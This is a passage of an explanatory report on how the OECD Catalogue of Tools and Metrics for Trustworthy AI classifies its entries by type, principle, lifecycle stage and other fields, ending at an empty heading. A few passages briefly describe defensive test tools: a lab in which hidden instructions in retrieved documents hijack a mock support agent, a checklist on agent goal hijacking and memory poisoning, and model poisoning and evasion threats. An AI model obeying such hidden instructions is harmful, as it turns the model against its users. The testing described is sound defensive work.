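# How the OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI Is Organised

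## What the catalogue is and where its classification came from

The OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI is a public online database of resources for building, checking and governing artificial intelligence systems. Its entries range from software that tests a model for bias to legal checklists and training courses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries at the end of 2023, runs the catalogue on OECD.AI, the website of its AI Policy Observatory. The OECD opened the observatory in February 2020 to share information on AI policy. The same site has a database of national AI policies, which covered 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions by January 2024 (OECD, 2024).

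### The OECD AI Principles

Every entry in the catalogue relates in some way to the OECD AI Principles. The OECD Council adopted them on 22 May 2019 as part of its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from them. By December 2023, eight non-member countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had joined the 38 OECD members in adhering to the Recommendation.

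There are ten principles. Five are recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. The other five, the values-based principles, concern AI systems themselves and the "AI actors" behind them, meaning anyone who plays an active part in developing or running a system. In their 2019 form they are:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities or protecting natural environments.
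- Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and non-discrimination, and should leave room for human decision.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough plain information to challenge the outcome.
- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk throughout its life, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
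- Accountability: AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

Ministers adopted a *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 3 May 2024. The preparatory report had proposed naming privacy in the heading of the second principle and moving traceability and risk management from robustness to accountability, on the ground that both apply to all five principles. This affects the catalogue slightly, because its classification dates from 2021 and uses the older headings. For example, a tool for keeping records of training data would have fit best under robustness in 2019, but by the report's reasoning it belongs under accountability.

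### Tools, metrics and use cases

In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, "trustworthy" means only that a system respects the OECD AI Principles.

The OECD has defined "tool" in two ways. The experts who designed the classification in 2021 meant "instruments and structured methods that can be leveraged by others" to put the principles into practice. By that definition, a bank's description of how it made its own fraud detector fairer is not a tool, but the bias-testing software it used is one, provided that other people can use it too. The definition in the catalogue's introduction is broader and includes "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", from program code to employee workshops. Under both definitions, the OECD divides tools into technical, procedural and educational ones.

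The looser wording probably better describes what a visitor will find. The entries that the OECD uploaded in October and November 2026 include a dataset of 10,000 examples, each pairing a harmful response with a safe one, and a charter whose signatories publicly support a set of principles for using AI in cybersecurity. The dataset passes the 2021 test, but the charter is closer to a pledge than to an instrument.

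Besides tools, the catalogue holds metrics, which it lists separately. A metric is a measure, often a formula, of one quality of an AI system, such as its fairness or accuracy. One widely used fairness measure, the demographic parity difference, takes the rate at which a system approves applicants in each group and subtracts the lowest rate from the highest:

Demographic parity difference = highest group approval rate − lowest group approval rate

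If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the difference in approval rates is 0.15. The formula for that difference is a metric, and a program that calculates it from a spreadsheet of past decisions is a tool. The catalogue lists one such program, a bias checker for beginners written in Python.

The third kind of content is the use case, a report by someone who has tried a tool, with a link to that tool's entry. The designers planned for use cases from the start and wanted each one to cover how the implementation went, what resources it took, and the tool's strengths, weaknesses and risks.

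The catalogue is intended for policy makers and for AI practitioners anywhere in the world. The OECD says they need it because tools are hard to find, and it is even harder to know which work best. The classification addresses only the first problem because of how its designers developed it.

### The 2020 survey

In early 2020 the OECD set up a Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), and one of the network's working groups worked on putting principles into practice. The group's members came from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and technical bodies. Its chairs were Adam Murray of the US State Department, Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft and Barry O'Brien of IBM.

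The group first surveyed what organisations were already doing to make AI trustworthy. The survey, run in June 2020, accepted only initiatives in use or being deployed, though they did not have to be complete. *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), the OECD paper that published the results, reports 75 submissions, while the group's blog post, *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, puts the number at "over 75". The private sector sent 51% of the submissions, multistakeholder groups 13%, the technical community 11%, the public sector 7%, and other kinds of organisation the remaining 18%.

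Respondents could link a submission to more than one principle. They linked 61% of submissions to transparency and explainability, 60% to human-centred values and fairness, and 43% to accountability. Robustness, security and safety followed at 40%, and inclusive growth and sustainable development at 29%.

The survey also asked which stages of the AI lifecycle each initiative covered, that is, which phases in the making and running of a system. Here the answers were strikingly even:

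| Lifecycle stage | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | 56% |
| Collecting and processing data | 49% |
| Building and interpreting the model | 55% |
| Verification and validation | 50% |
| Deployment | 53% |
| Operation and monitoring | 49% |

Adding up the percentages shows that respondents claimed, on average, about 2.3 of the five principles and 3.1 of the six lifecycle stages per submission. A label that applies to half of all entries does little to narrow a search, and in this sample the lifecycle stage was less useful than the principle for distinguishing submissions.

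These shares can't be taken to represent the whole field, because they describe only 75 initiatives whose backers chose to answer a questionnaire. Most of the backers were companies, especially among technical tools, a sizeable proportion of which came from large firms such as IBM, Google and Microsoft. All three firms also had people in the working group, but the group barred experts from reviewing submissions from their own organisations.

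Each expert received six to eight randomly assigned submissions, ranked them by their relevance to the principles, and noted common strengths, weaknesses and gaps. The experts completed 254 reviews, an average of 3.4 per submission.

What they kept reporting was that the submissions were too unlike each other to compare. Some were toolkits or frameworks that other people could adopt. Others were simply applications of AI to a particular goal, such as preventing fraud or detecting disease. A few did no more than draw attention to a document or report on some AI topic. The group sorted the submissions into these three categories and built its classification for the first alone, which is where the insistence on reuse in its definition of a tool comes from. (Confusingly, the 2021 paper's name for the applications of AI is "use cases". In the catalogue today the term means a user's report on a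 tool.)

### The seven dimensions of the 2021 framework

The OECD published the resulting scheme in *Tools for trustworthy AI* on 28 June 2021, according to its page for the paper. In practice, the framework is a form with 25 fields under seven headings, which the working group called dimensions. Many of the fields offer a fixed list of answers.

| Dimension | Fields | What it records |
|---|---|---|
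| Description | 3 | The tool's name, a link and a short summary of its purpose |
| Origin | 5 | Who made the tool, what kind of organisation they are, where and when it appeared, and a contact address |
| Categorisation | 2 | Whether the tool is technical, procedural or educational, and its finer class, such as toolkit or guideline |
| Scope | 7 | The technology platforms, users, policy areas, places and lifecycle stages the tool is for, and the people its use will affect |
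| Alignment with international AI principles | 1 | How relevant the tool is to each of the OECD AI Principles, and to human oversight |
| Adoption potential | 5 | How mature and up to date the tool is, its licence terms, and the resources and people it needs |
| Implementation incentives | 2 | The benefits a user can expect, and any mechanism that enforces the tool's use |

The items under alignment come from the OECD, except human oversight, which the group later added from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines.

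The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit was one of seven tools on which the group tried out the form. Its entry describes it as a way to measure fairness, under many different definitions, in large machine learning workflows. The entry lists its origin as a private company, its type as technical and its finer class as toolkit. Under adoption potential, the entry notes that the toolkit is open source and that people have already used it in several projects. The group wanted readers to be able to compare such an entry with others, such as the one for a Danish government game, also among the seven, that teaches small businesses about ethical dilemmas in using data. A reader can quickly see that the two tools have almost nothing in common except that both concern responsible AI.

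The group wrote that the framework "does not assess the quality or completeness of an individual tool", and none of the 25 fields is a score. In the trial, representatives of the organisations that had created the tools categorised them, including in fields that look like judgements, such as maturity, expected benefits and required resources. The resource ratings were their own subjective estimates. The benefit they named most often was a lower risk of AI system failure. This was what they hoped their own products would achieve, and the form did not require evidence for it.

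There is a reasonable case for leaving quality out. The group's experts had just found that they could not make valid comparisons across 75 very different submissions, and it would have been hard to justify rating bias-detection software and a trade union's workplace guidelines on the same scale. The group also argued that the form could help people identify which types of tool suit a given context, which does not require a ranking.

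The drawback is that weak tools are listed beside strong ones. Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined AI governance tools from around the world in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. They found at least 12 items in the OECD catalogue that mention, recommend or build in "off-label" measures, meaning measurement methods used outside the settings they suit. Kaye and Dixon both belong to the OECD's expert network. They saw promise in the 2021 framework and suggested adapting it to help publishers of tool collections act as better gatekeepers. They think anyone who hosts such a collection is partly responsible for the quality of its contents. The OECD takes a narrower view of its duties. Its staff check submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer on the site states that neither the OECD nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools. The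 12 items give users good reason to take that disclaimer literally.

### Launch and partners

The working group had planned from the outset to turn the framework into a live database on OECD.AI as part of its programme for 2021 and 2022. *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (Perset, 2022), a set of slides dated 6 December 2022, gave the launch date as "December 2022 or January 2023", still to be confirmed. The exact day is uncertain, but the catalogue was online by the time Kaye and Dixon finished their research on 31 October 2023. They counted it among the largest collections of its kind.

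Perset, a member of the OECD's staff, presented the catalogue as a joint effort with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The OECD's full list of partners also includes the European Commission, the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups. Two British partners collect material themselves. The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques contains examples, gathered by government and industry, of businesses checking their AI systems. The AI Standards Hub supplies entries from its own database of AI standards, as Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. A student programme at Duke University also contributed.

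The remaining partners are the bodies through which business, trade unions and civil society advise the OECD. In 2021, well before the public launch, one of them, Business at OECD, started a project that included evaluating specific AI systems using the OECD's database of tools.

By April 2024, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* held more than 700 tools, including 34 specifically for generative AI. It was still growing in November 2026, when the newest entries in its tool list were a directory of security grades for the connectors that link AI agents to outside software, and a test environment that measures how often instructions hidden in a document can hijack an AI assistant.

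## Technical, procedural and educational tools

The catalogue's broadest division is by tool type. Most entries in the tool list are labelled "Technical", "Procedural" or "Educational", and a few have two or all three labels. The type depends on how a tool works, not on the quality it promotes. A team that wants a fairer hiring system could measure its bias with software (technical), work through a checklist (procedural) or send staff on a course (educational).

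The OECD paper of 2021 divides the three types into sub-types:

| Tool type | Sub-types |
|---|---|
| Technical (6) | Toolkits, toolboxes and software tools; technical documentation; technical certification; technical standards; product development or lifecycle tools; technical validation tools |
| Procedural (9) | Guidelines; governance frameworks; codes of conduct for particular sectors; collective agreements; risk management tools; product development or lifecycle tools; certification; process standards; process-related documentation |
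| Educational (4) | Change management processes; capacity and awareness building; inclusive design guidance; educational materials and training programmes |

### Technical tools

Technical tools deal with specific problems in an AI system, such as bias, unexplained outputs, poor performance or vulnerability to attack. According to the OECD, most are open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

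Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, is a typical example. The OECD's *Microsoft Fairlearn* entry describes an interactive dashboard for examining how fair a model is and a set of algorithms for making it fairer. A smaller program in the catalogue, the AI Bias Auditing Tool, uses Fairlearn for its measurements. According to the OECD description, the user uploads a spreadsheet, then picks one column that holds a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and another that holds the outcome. The program calculates each group's approval rate and the demographic parity difference. For the lending model in the earlier example, the report would show a difference of 0.15, with charts.

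The auditing tool only measures the gap. A lender could use Fairlearn's algorithms to try to close it, though this might make the model less accurate. Fairlearn's developers warn that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, because some causes of unfairness are social. The figure of 0.15 also does not show why the groups differ or whether the lender has a good reason for treating them differently.

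Other technical tools attack a system to find weaknesses. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, which the OECD added in November 2026, sets up a mock support agent that retrieves documents containing hidden instructions. It tests five attacks on three models, with no defence and with each of four defences, for a total of 75 combinations. A script then checks the replies and logs to separate attempts from successful harm. This distinction matters when choosing a defence, because an agent that starts to obey a hidden instruction but gets no further has done no damage.

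IBM's Adversarial Robustness 360 Toolbox, an example in the 2021 paper, covers four threats to machine learning models: evasion (altering an input to cause a wrong output), poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (working out private facts about the training data).

### Procedural tools

Procedural tools guide the people and organisations around an AI system. Using one often means answering questions, following steps or agreeing to rules. In the 2020 survey, they came from a wider range of organisations than technical tools did, including governments and trade unions.

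New Zealand's Algorithm Impact Assessment Toolkit is for government agencies. It helps them to keep the commitments in the country's Algorithm Charter, which signatories have used since 2020 to promise careful and open use of algorithms. The OECD's *Algorithm Impact Assessment Toolkit* entry describes four documents:

- **Threshold questionnaire:** the agency fills this in while planning a new or different algorithm, to find out whether it presents a higher risk.
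- **Full questionnaire:** for a higher-risk algorithm, the agency goes on to explain how it works, who governs it, what effects it could have and how to reduce the risks. Staff may have to keep updating their answers during development.
- **User guide:** this has explanations and case studies for staff who are completing the assessment.
- **Report template:** the agency uses this to summarise the main risks and controls for decision-makers.

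An agency with a low-risk algorithm can stop after the first questionnaire. This saves paperwork but relies heavily on answers that staff give before they have built anything.

The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission created a comparable assessment for public and private organisations. According to the OECD's *Human Rights Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* entry, Part A has questions about the system's purpose and its treatment of people. The organisation must work out whether the system is high-risk for human rights, whether it treats people differently on legally protected grounds, and whether any such difference is justified. Part B covers how to reduce the problems found in Part A.

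Here a procedural tool builds on the result of a technical one. The lender could enter its gap of 0.15 as evidence in Part A, but it would then have to decide whether the gap is justified, which it can't learn from the metric.

Procedural tools can produce scores too. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a mandatory questionnaire that supports a federal directive on automated decisions. It has 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* entry, and the answers determine the system's impact level. The AI Fairness Checklist is much more flexible. The OECD's *AI Fairness Checklist* entry says the creators expect teams to add, revise or remove items, and want the list to prompt discussion. Like Fairlearn's developers, they warn that it won't guarantee fairness.

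### Educational tools

Educational tools inform and train people who build AI systems, work with them or are affected by them. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues found in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) that these tools are the least common of the three types.

One of the best-known educational tools is Elements of AI, a series of free online courses that began in Finland. The 2021 paper lists it as an example, and the Slovak edition has its own catalogue entry, *Elements of AI to Slovakia (AIslovakIA)*. The course requires no technical background, takes about 25 to 50 hours of short lessons and exercises, and leads to a certificate. MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki, which created the series, also offer a second part on building AI and recommend some basic programming skills for it.

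They report more than 2 million sign-ups, but the learner count in the catalogue entry is in the hundreds of thousands. Many people may have signed up and never started, or the entry may be out of date.

Some educational tools are games, like the Danish one about data ethics. A board game from the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) prepares workers' representatives to negotiate about AI. According to the OECD's *ETUI AI boardgame* entry, players first learn the terminology and map the uses of AI in different sectors, with their risks and opportunities. They then play employers, unions, developers, parents and others, and look for shared solutions to workplace scenarios involving issues such as surveillance or automated decisions. The last component is a guide for people negotiating over an actual system.

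The benefits of such tools are hard to check. A union negotiator who has played the game may well get a better agreement, but playing it doesn't change any AI system.

### Where the types overlap

Four of the six technical sub-types have procedural counterparts: documentation, certification, standards, and product development or lifecycle tools. The difference between technical and procedural tools can be fairly clear for standards, as two examples from the engineering association IEEE show. One, which the 2021 paper classifies as technical, sets out measurable levels of transparency for testing autonomous systems. The other, a procedural tool, helps engineers consider how their products affect human well-being.

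Lifecycle tools are harder to classify because the sub-type has the same name under both types. The framework's form lists it only once, so anyone who picks it has to choose the type separately, with only the general definitions as guidance.

The word "toolkit" doesn't reliably indicate a tool's type either. It belongs to the first technical sub-type, but New Zealand's toolkit consists of questionnaires and guidance. The OECD's entry for the *AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit* describes a table in which users rate each risk as high, medium, low or non-applicable and find practical steps for reducing it.

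The distinction between technical and procedural tools is least clear for documentation. Google's Model Card Toolkit and Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets both help developers record essential facts for other people, yet the 2021 paper classes the toolkit as technical and Datasheets as procedural. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) describes a model card as a structured way to report where a trained model came from, how to use it and how it performed in evaluation. A datasheet describes a dataset. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Datasheets for Datasets* entry, it is meant to help creators reflect on how they make, distribute and maintain the data, and to help other people judge whether the data suits their task.

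The Model Card Toolkit and Datasheets probably have different labels because the toolkit is software. Google Research supplied a schema (a standard file structure for the facts) and a web page template for displaying them, whereas people need only the list of questions to fill in a datasheet. But the 2021 paper describes the toolkit as a "documentation framework", which would suit Datasheets equally well. Companies also categorised their own tools when the working group tried out its form, so the labels may differ simply because Google's staff chose one and Microsoft's staff chose the other.

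Some tools belong to two types. The Negotia AI Governance System is a framework for managing AI in the workplace, and according to its OECD entry, it is partly meant to help workers understand such systems. The 2021 paper gives it as an example of both a procedural and an educational tool, although in the trial of the form it counted only as educational.

Some entries in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now have more than one type label. On 29 August 2026, these included three of the first 20 entries listed. A handbook on high-risk AI in policing and border control was labelled educational and procedural. A Colombian web application that assesses the maturity of an organisation's AI governance and generates a plan for improving it was labelled technical and procedural. A risk management framework for whole enterprises had all three labels.

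The other way is to split the tool into separate entries. Australia's government AI platform, GovAI, has two, with the same upload date. The educational entry, the OECD's *GovAI Interactive Learning Environment*, describes a training site where public servants take courses and practise with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The technical entry, the OECD's *GovAI Solutions Environment*, covers services for developers, who get cloud accounts with security controls already in place and a single gateway to approved models, so each agency doesn't have to negotiate its own contracts.

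Splitting probably serves users better here, because an office worker learning to write prompts and a developer building a chatbot want different things. But it complicates counting, because GovAI counts as two tools, while the enterprise framework counts as one but appears under three types.

Similar tools can have different labels. The Unofficial OWASP Agentic Top 10 Checklist is a browser-based self-assessment, much like the Colombian application, but the OECD lists it as procedural only. Readers looking for a self-assessment or a documentation template may therefore need to search under both types.

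### The newest entries

On 19 November 2026, 13 of the 20 newest entries were technical and the other seven were procedural. Only one of the technical entries, TrustedMCP, was also labelled educational, and none of the procedural ones were. TrustedMCP is the directory of security grades for AI agents' connectors, and perhaps counts as educational because it shows users which problem to fix first.

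Seven of the 20 tools at least partly concern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Bernstein, a technical tool, runs several agents in parallel in separate workspaces and tests each agent's output before merging it with the rest. OpenGuardrails lets an organisation send every model request and response to a checking service for a verdict.

Among the procedural tools, the AI System Inventory and Agent Register records each agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and any risky combinations of them. The OWASP checklist has 30 checks for ten risks, including the hijacking of an agent's goal and the poisoning of its memory. For each check, users note their evidence, any gaps and what to do next. The working group's sub-types can accommodate such products, although the group is very unlikely to have had them in mind in 2021. For example, the checklist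 is a risk management tool, and the prompt injection lab is a technical validation tool.

Most of the remaining technical entries test models. EduFair-Bench, for instance, checks whether an AI tutor teaches equally well when a simulated student's gender, first language or social background changes.

These 20 entries fill a single page and aren't a sample of the whole catalogue, and their mix depends heavily on recent submissions. On the August page, 15 entries were technical, four educational and three procedural, counting entries with several labels once under each label. Organisations also submit tools in batches. In November, two entries from CREST, a body for the cybersecurity profession, and two from the AI Assurance Institute made up four of the seven procedural tools.

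### Entries that stretch the word "tool"

Some entries from June 2026 do not obviously help anyone make AI more trustworthy. One is FlowMS, which the OECD labels as technical. According to the OECD's *FlowMS* entry, it is an AI system that analyses water-meter data from Amazon's buildings and alerts employees when a building uses more than usual, for instance because of a leak. Under the 2021 scheme, it would be an application of AI, like the fraud and disease detectors that the working group separated from tools. It also fits poorly with the definition on the OECD's *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics* page, which still requires something that people can use to implement the principles.

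One argument for still including it is that it saves water, which fits the first OECD principle that AI should benefit people and the planet. But the same reasoning would let in almost any useful AI system, such as a route planner that saves fuel.

Amazon's Nova Premier, a general-purpose model that processes text, images and video, is a different sort of misfit. The OECD's *Amazon Nova Premier* entry is mostly about how Amazon tested the model for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) presented the evaluation, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. For the weapons risk, Amazon ran automated benchmarks and worked with outside specialists who probed the model for weaknesses and studied how much it could help someone do harm. Amazon concluded that the model was below Amazon's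 critical threshold and suitable for release.

Other developers could learn from that procedure, but using Nova Premier wouldn't in itself make their systems safer. The entry would make more sense if it described the evaluation method. The August list showed no tool type for it, and none of the three types suits a model.

Amazon also described the Nova Premier tests in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of a voluntary scheme in which organisations report how they manage AI risks. The OECD has connected version 2.0 of that scheme to the catalogue, so that participants can refer to tools they already use and contribute new ones. More entries about companies' own products may follow, because a company reporting on itself will naturally think of those products first.

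Two other entries from June are harder to judge. SegMate is an open-source toolkit that others can use, but its purpose is to apply computer vision to climate change. Fuel iX is a commercial platform for building generative AI applications. Its central controls and monitoring could help a company oversee those applications, so it fits the description of a tool for trustworthy AI better than FlowMS does.

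A broad definition lets the catalogue include New Zealand's questionnaires and the union board game, which a catalogue of software alone would leave out. The OECD could also add registers of AI agents without first revising its scheme. However, users who filter for technical tools may find a leak detector among the bias tests. The breadth also creates a problem for researchers who rely on the OECD's labels. Papademas and colleagues adopted those labels without recoding the entries, and a study that did the same today would count FlowMS and Fairlearn as one technical tool each.

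The OECD could keep the catalogue broad and avoid much of this problem by bringing back the separate category for applications of AI that the working group used in 2021. People interested in saving water could still find FlowMS, and people looking for ways to test a model wouldn't have to read the FlowMS description to rule it out.

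## Principles, lifecycle stages, users, sectors and licences

A tool's type shows how it works. The catalogue's other fields cover what the tool is for, who should use it, when, where and on what terms. For most of these, the 2021 form offered a fixed list of answers. The table below lists the main fields with the closest field names on today's entry pages. The matches in the last column are based on similar wording in the names.

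| 2021 field | Options in 2021, besides "other" | Name today |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to AI principles | A grade for each of 11 items | Objective(s) |
| Lifecycle stages covered | Planning and design; data collection and processing; model building and interpretation; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; all stages | Lifecycle stage(s) |
| Target users | Business leaders for AI systems; technical developers; IT specialists; researchers; system operators; executive management; government agencies; data scientists; project managers; HR managers; all employees | Target users |
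| Target stakeholder group | Academia; trade unions; private sector; civil society; technical community; public sector; international governmental organisations | Target groups |
| Impacted stakeholders | Employees; specific policy communities; consumers; regulators; management | Impacted stakeholders |
| Stakeholders involved | IT, operations or all employees; business unions; trade unions; clients; suppliers; government agencies | People involved |
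| Policy area | 20 areas, from agriculture to transport | Target sector(s) |
| Geographical scope | International; OECD countries; particular regions or countries | Geographical scope |
| Technology platform | Neutral; specific to one platform; multi-platform | Technology platforms |
| Degree of free use | Subscription fee; one-time licence fee; free to use (Creative Commons); open source | Usage rights |
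| Required resources | IT skills; domain expertise; data; IT infrastructure; operational infrastructure; financing | Required skills |

### From graded principles to objectives

The 2021 form was used to grade each tool's relevance to the five values-based principles, human oversight and the five recommendations to governments. According to the OECD paper, five of the seven tools in the trial were highly relevant to human-centred values and to accountability. Four were highly relevant to the recommendation on building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market.

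Entries now have objectives instead, meaning the qualities a tool is supposed to promote. An objective is a plain label, so a program that only measures bias and a long questionnaire with one question about bias can both have "fairness". But objectives are more specific than principles. Transparency and explainability are now separate labels, while the 2020 survey could not show whether the 61% of submissions linked to "transparency and explainability" offered the first, the second or both.

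The table below matches some of the objectives to the 2019 version of the principles. The matches are inferred from the wording of the principles, and the list of objectives may not be complete.

| Objective | Closest principle | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | Close |
| Transparency; explainability | Transparency and explainability | Close |
| Robustness; safety; digital security | Robustness, security and safety | Close |
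| Human agency and control | Human-centred values and fairness | Fairly loose: the 2021 form graded human oversight separately |
| Privacy | Human-centred values and fairness | Loose: in the principle's text but not in its heading |
| Data governance and traceability | Robustness or accountability | Split between two principles |
| Environmental sustainability | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Loose: covers only part of the principle |

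Privacy tools fit the principles loosely. It was hard to tell from the 2019 headings alone where they belonged. The 2024 revision helped by changing the second heading to "Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy", as *Technical Briefing*, a guide to AI and ethics, gives it. But a tool that stops a model from leaking personal records still serves security as much as privacy.

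The OECD AI Principles placed traceability under robustness in 2019, but the report that prepared their 2024 revision favoured moving it to accountability. The catalogue's page for Data Shapley, a metric that estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance, reflects the newer view. It links the metric to "Data Governance & Traceability" on the basis that the estimates help with auditing and with accountability for what goes into a dataset.

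Environmental sustainability fits least well, because it can mean either reducing AI's own environmental impact or using AI to help the environment. The AI Energy Score, which the OECD added in June 2026, rates how efficiently AI models use energy, while FlowMS, the water-leak detector, uses AI to save water. The first principle covers both. But when Papademas and colleagues counted tools for this objective, they considered only AI's own impact, such as its energy use or carbon footprint, which excludes FlowMS. The principle also covers reducing inequality, which doesn't naturally belong under sustainability.

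### Lifecycle stages

The six lifecycle stages have hardly changed since 2021, except that the labels are now verbs, such as "Plan & design" and "Verify & validate". It is less clear what the stages mean for a given tool. The 2021 form had a question about the stages that a tool "helps to implement", which could be the stages when people use the tool or the stages whose problems it addresses. For example, a model card documents the modelling stage, but a customer may read it after the model is in operation.

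The labels on similar tools also differ. In November 2026 the OECD listed the Indirect Prompt Injection Lab under "Verify & validate" alone. TrustLLM, a benchmark for the trustworthiness of language models, had both that label and "Operate & monitor". A company could run either test before launch and repeat it afterwards, so it is hard to see why only one should count as a monitoring tool.

### Users and other people

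Four fields concern people, and they are easy to mix up. Suppose a bank buys a program that checks its lending model for bias. The target users are the data scientists who run it, and the target stakeholder group is the private sector. The people involved might include IT staff and the model's supplier. The impacted stakeholders are the loan applicants, who are classed as "consumers".

The list of target users is the most useful of the four for someone looking for a tool, but it is a list of jobs in organisations. It includes HR managers but not union negotiators, so the European Trade Union Institute's board game for workers' representatives would have to go under "all employees" or "other". The 11 groups also leave out members of the public, such as someone who wants to challenge a benefits decision made by an algorithm.

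### Sectors and places

The 20 policy areas in the OECD's 2021 form include ordinary sectors, such as health, education, farming and transport, as well as subjects of government policy, such as competition, tax and corporate governance. Entry pages now have a field for target sectors, which is probably clearer to a hospital or an insurer.

Many tools have no particular sector, and renaming the field doesn't solve that problem. In the 2020 survey, the three most common policy areas could apply to almost any AI tool: innovation (43% of submissions), science and technology (38%), and digital economy (30%). Industry and entrepreneurship came fourth (23%).

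Geographical scope is more informative, especially for procedural tools, and differs from country of origin. One entry from October 2026 is a dataset that links obligations under the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect. Its listed origin is Germany, but it is just as useful to a French company. By contrast, a checklist from Qatar on AI and data protection applies Qatari law, so a company elsewhere could reuse little more than its structure.

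### Licences, skills and maturity

Entry pages now have a field for usage rights, which gives the broad class, such as open source. At least some also have a separate licence field, which can give the exact terms. These terms matter to a company that wants to alter a tool or build it into a product.

Neither field necessarily covers everything an entry describes. FairLens, a Python program that finds bias in data, has the open-source licence BSD 3. According to its OECD entry, users can remove the bias with a feature of the Synthesized platform, a separate product. A lender who filtered for open-source tools and chose FairLens would get the program for finding bias under that licence, but not necessarily the feature for removing it.

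On the 2021 form, creators estimated how much of each resource their tool required. For the seven trial tools, they reported medium or high needs for domain expertise and data, but low or medium needs for financing. The form had six named options for maturity: project stage, in development, running code, implemented in one project, implemented in multiple projects, and "not relevant anymore". Creators also indicated whether they kept the tool up to date continuously, through periodic reviews or not at all.

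The form also covered the reasons to adopt a tool. Expected benefits included a lower risk of system failure, cheaper or faster implementation, better results, easier scaling and responsible implementation. Enforcement mechanisms ranged from an ethics board or an internal ombudsman to certification and government regulation.

The "Risk management stage(s)" field on today's pages was not in the 2021 form. The OECD entry for Ontario's human rights assessment includes this field, which could help distinguish the assessment's two parts. Part A is for identifying risks and Part B is for reducing them, but an organisation might do both during planning and design, so the lifecycle field wouldn't separate them.

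### Classifying New Zealand's toolkit

New Zealand's Algorithm Impact Assessment Toolkit shows how much judgement the fields require. The values below are inferences from the OECD's published description of the toolkit, using the 2021 options, not the OECD's own labels.

| Field | Inferred value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to principles | High for transparency, accountability and human-centred values; medium for robustness; low for inclusive growth | The toolkit supports a charter on transparency and accountability; bias, privacy, reliability and security are among the risks described |
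| Objectives | Transparency, fairness, privacy | As above |
| Lifecycle stages | Planning and design; arguably all stages | Agencies start at the planning stage and may update their answers throughout development |
| Target users | Government agencies | Stated directly |
| Target stakeholder group | Public sector | Stated directly |
| Policy area | Public governance | The toolkit covers government algorithms of any kind |
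| Geographical scope | New Zealand | The charter is a national one |
| Impacted stakeholders | Other: members of the public | "Consumers" is the nearest named option |
| Degree of free use | Probably free to use | No mention of a fee or licence |
| Required resources | Domain expertise and some IT skills | Staff must explain how the algorithm works and who governs it |
| Maturity | Unclear | No figure for completed assessments |

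Users, scope and policy area took no effort to choose. The objectives were much harder, because the description mentions accuracy, bias, transparency, explainability, reliability, accountability, inequality, privacy and security. Someone could reasonably tick nearly every objective, and the toolkit would then appear in nearly every search. The old grades would at least have shown which principles mattered most.

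The toolkit's lifecycle label depends on how one interprets the field. The toolkit could be listed under the planning stage alone, because agencies begin using it then, or under all six stages, because its questions about governance and possible impacts concern the algorithm's whole life.

### Which objectives have the most tools

Papademas and colleagues counted the labels across the whole catalogue, which held 938 tools on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems or organisations that meet set criteria. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability had far fewer tools.

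The order varied somewhat by tool type. Transparency, robustness and fairness together accounted for most technical tools. Among procedural tools, privacy replaced robustness in the top three, which makes sense since many are checklists and data policies. The few educational tools mostly covered broad subjects such as transparency, privacy, fairness and human control. Few tools of any type covered explainability, security or sustainability.

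Papademas and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because explaining a complex model is technically harder than documenting it, and because the line between explainability and transparency is unclear. The second reason weakens their finding, because if the people who label entries cannot agree on the line, some explainability tools will end up under transparency and the gap will look bigger than it is. The study took the OECD's labels as given, including those that ChatGPT had suggested, so it can't show how often this happened.

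A low count also doesn't prove that practitioners lack tools. IBM's AI Explainability 360, one of the examples in the 2021 paper, is a collection of algorithms, guides and tutorials, but would count as one tool. The evidence for a shortage of sustainability tools is stronger, because earlier reviews of AI ethics guidelines found that they neglected sustainability too.

### Findings that rest on 24 trust marks

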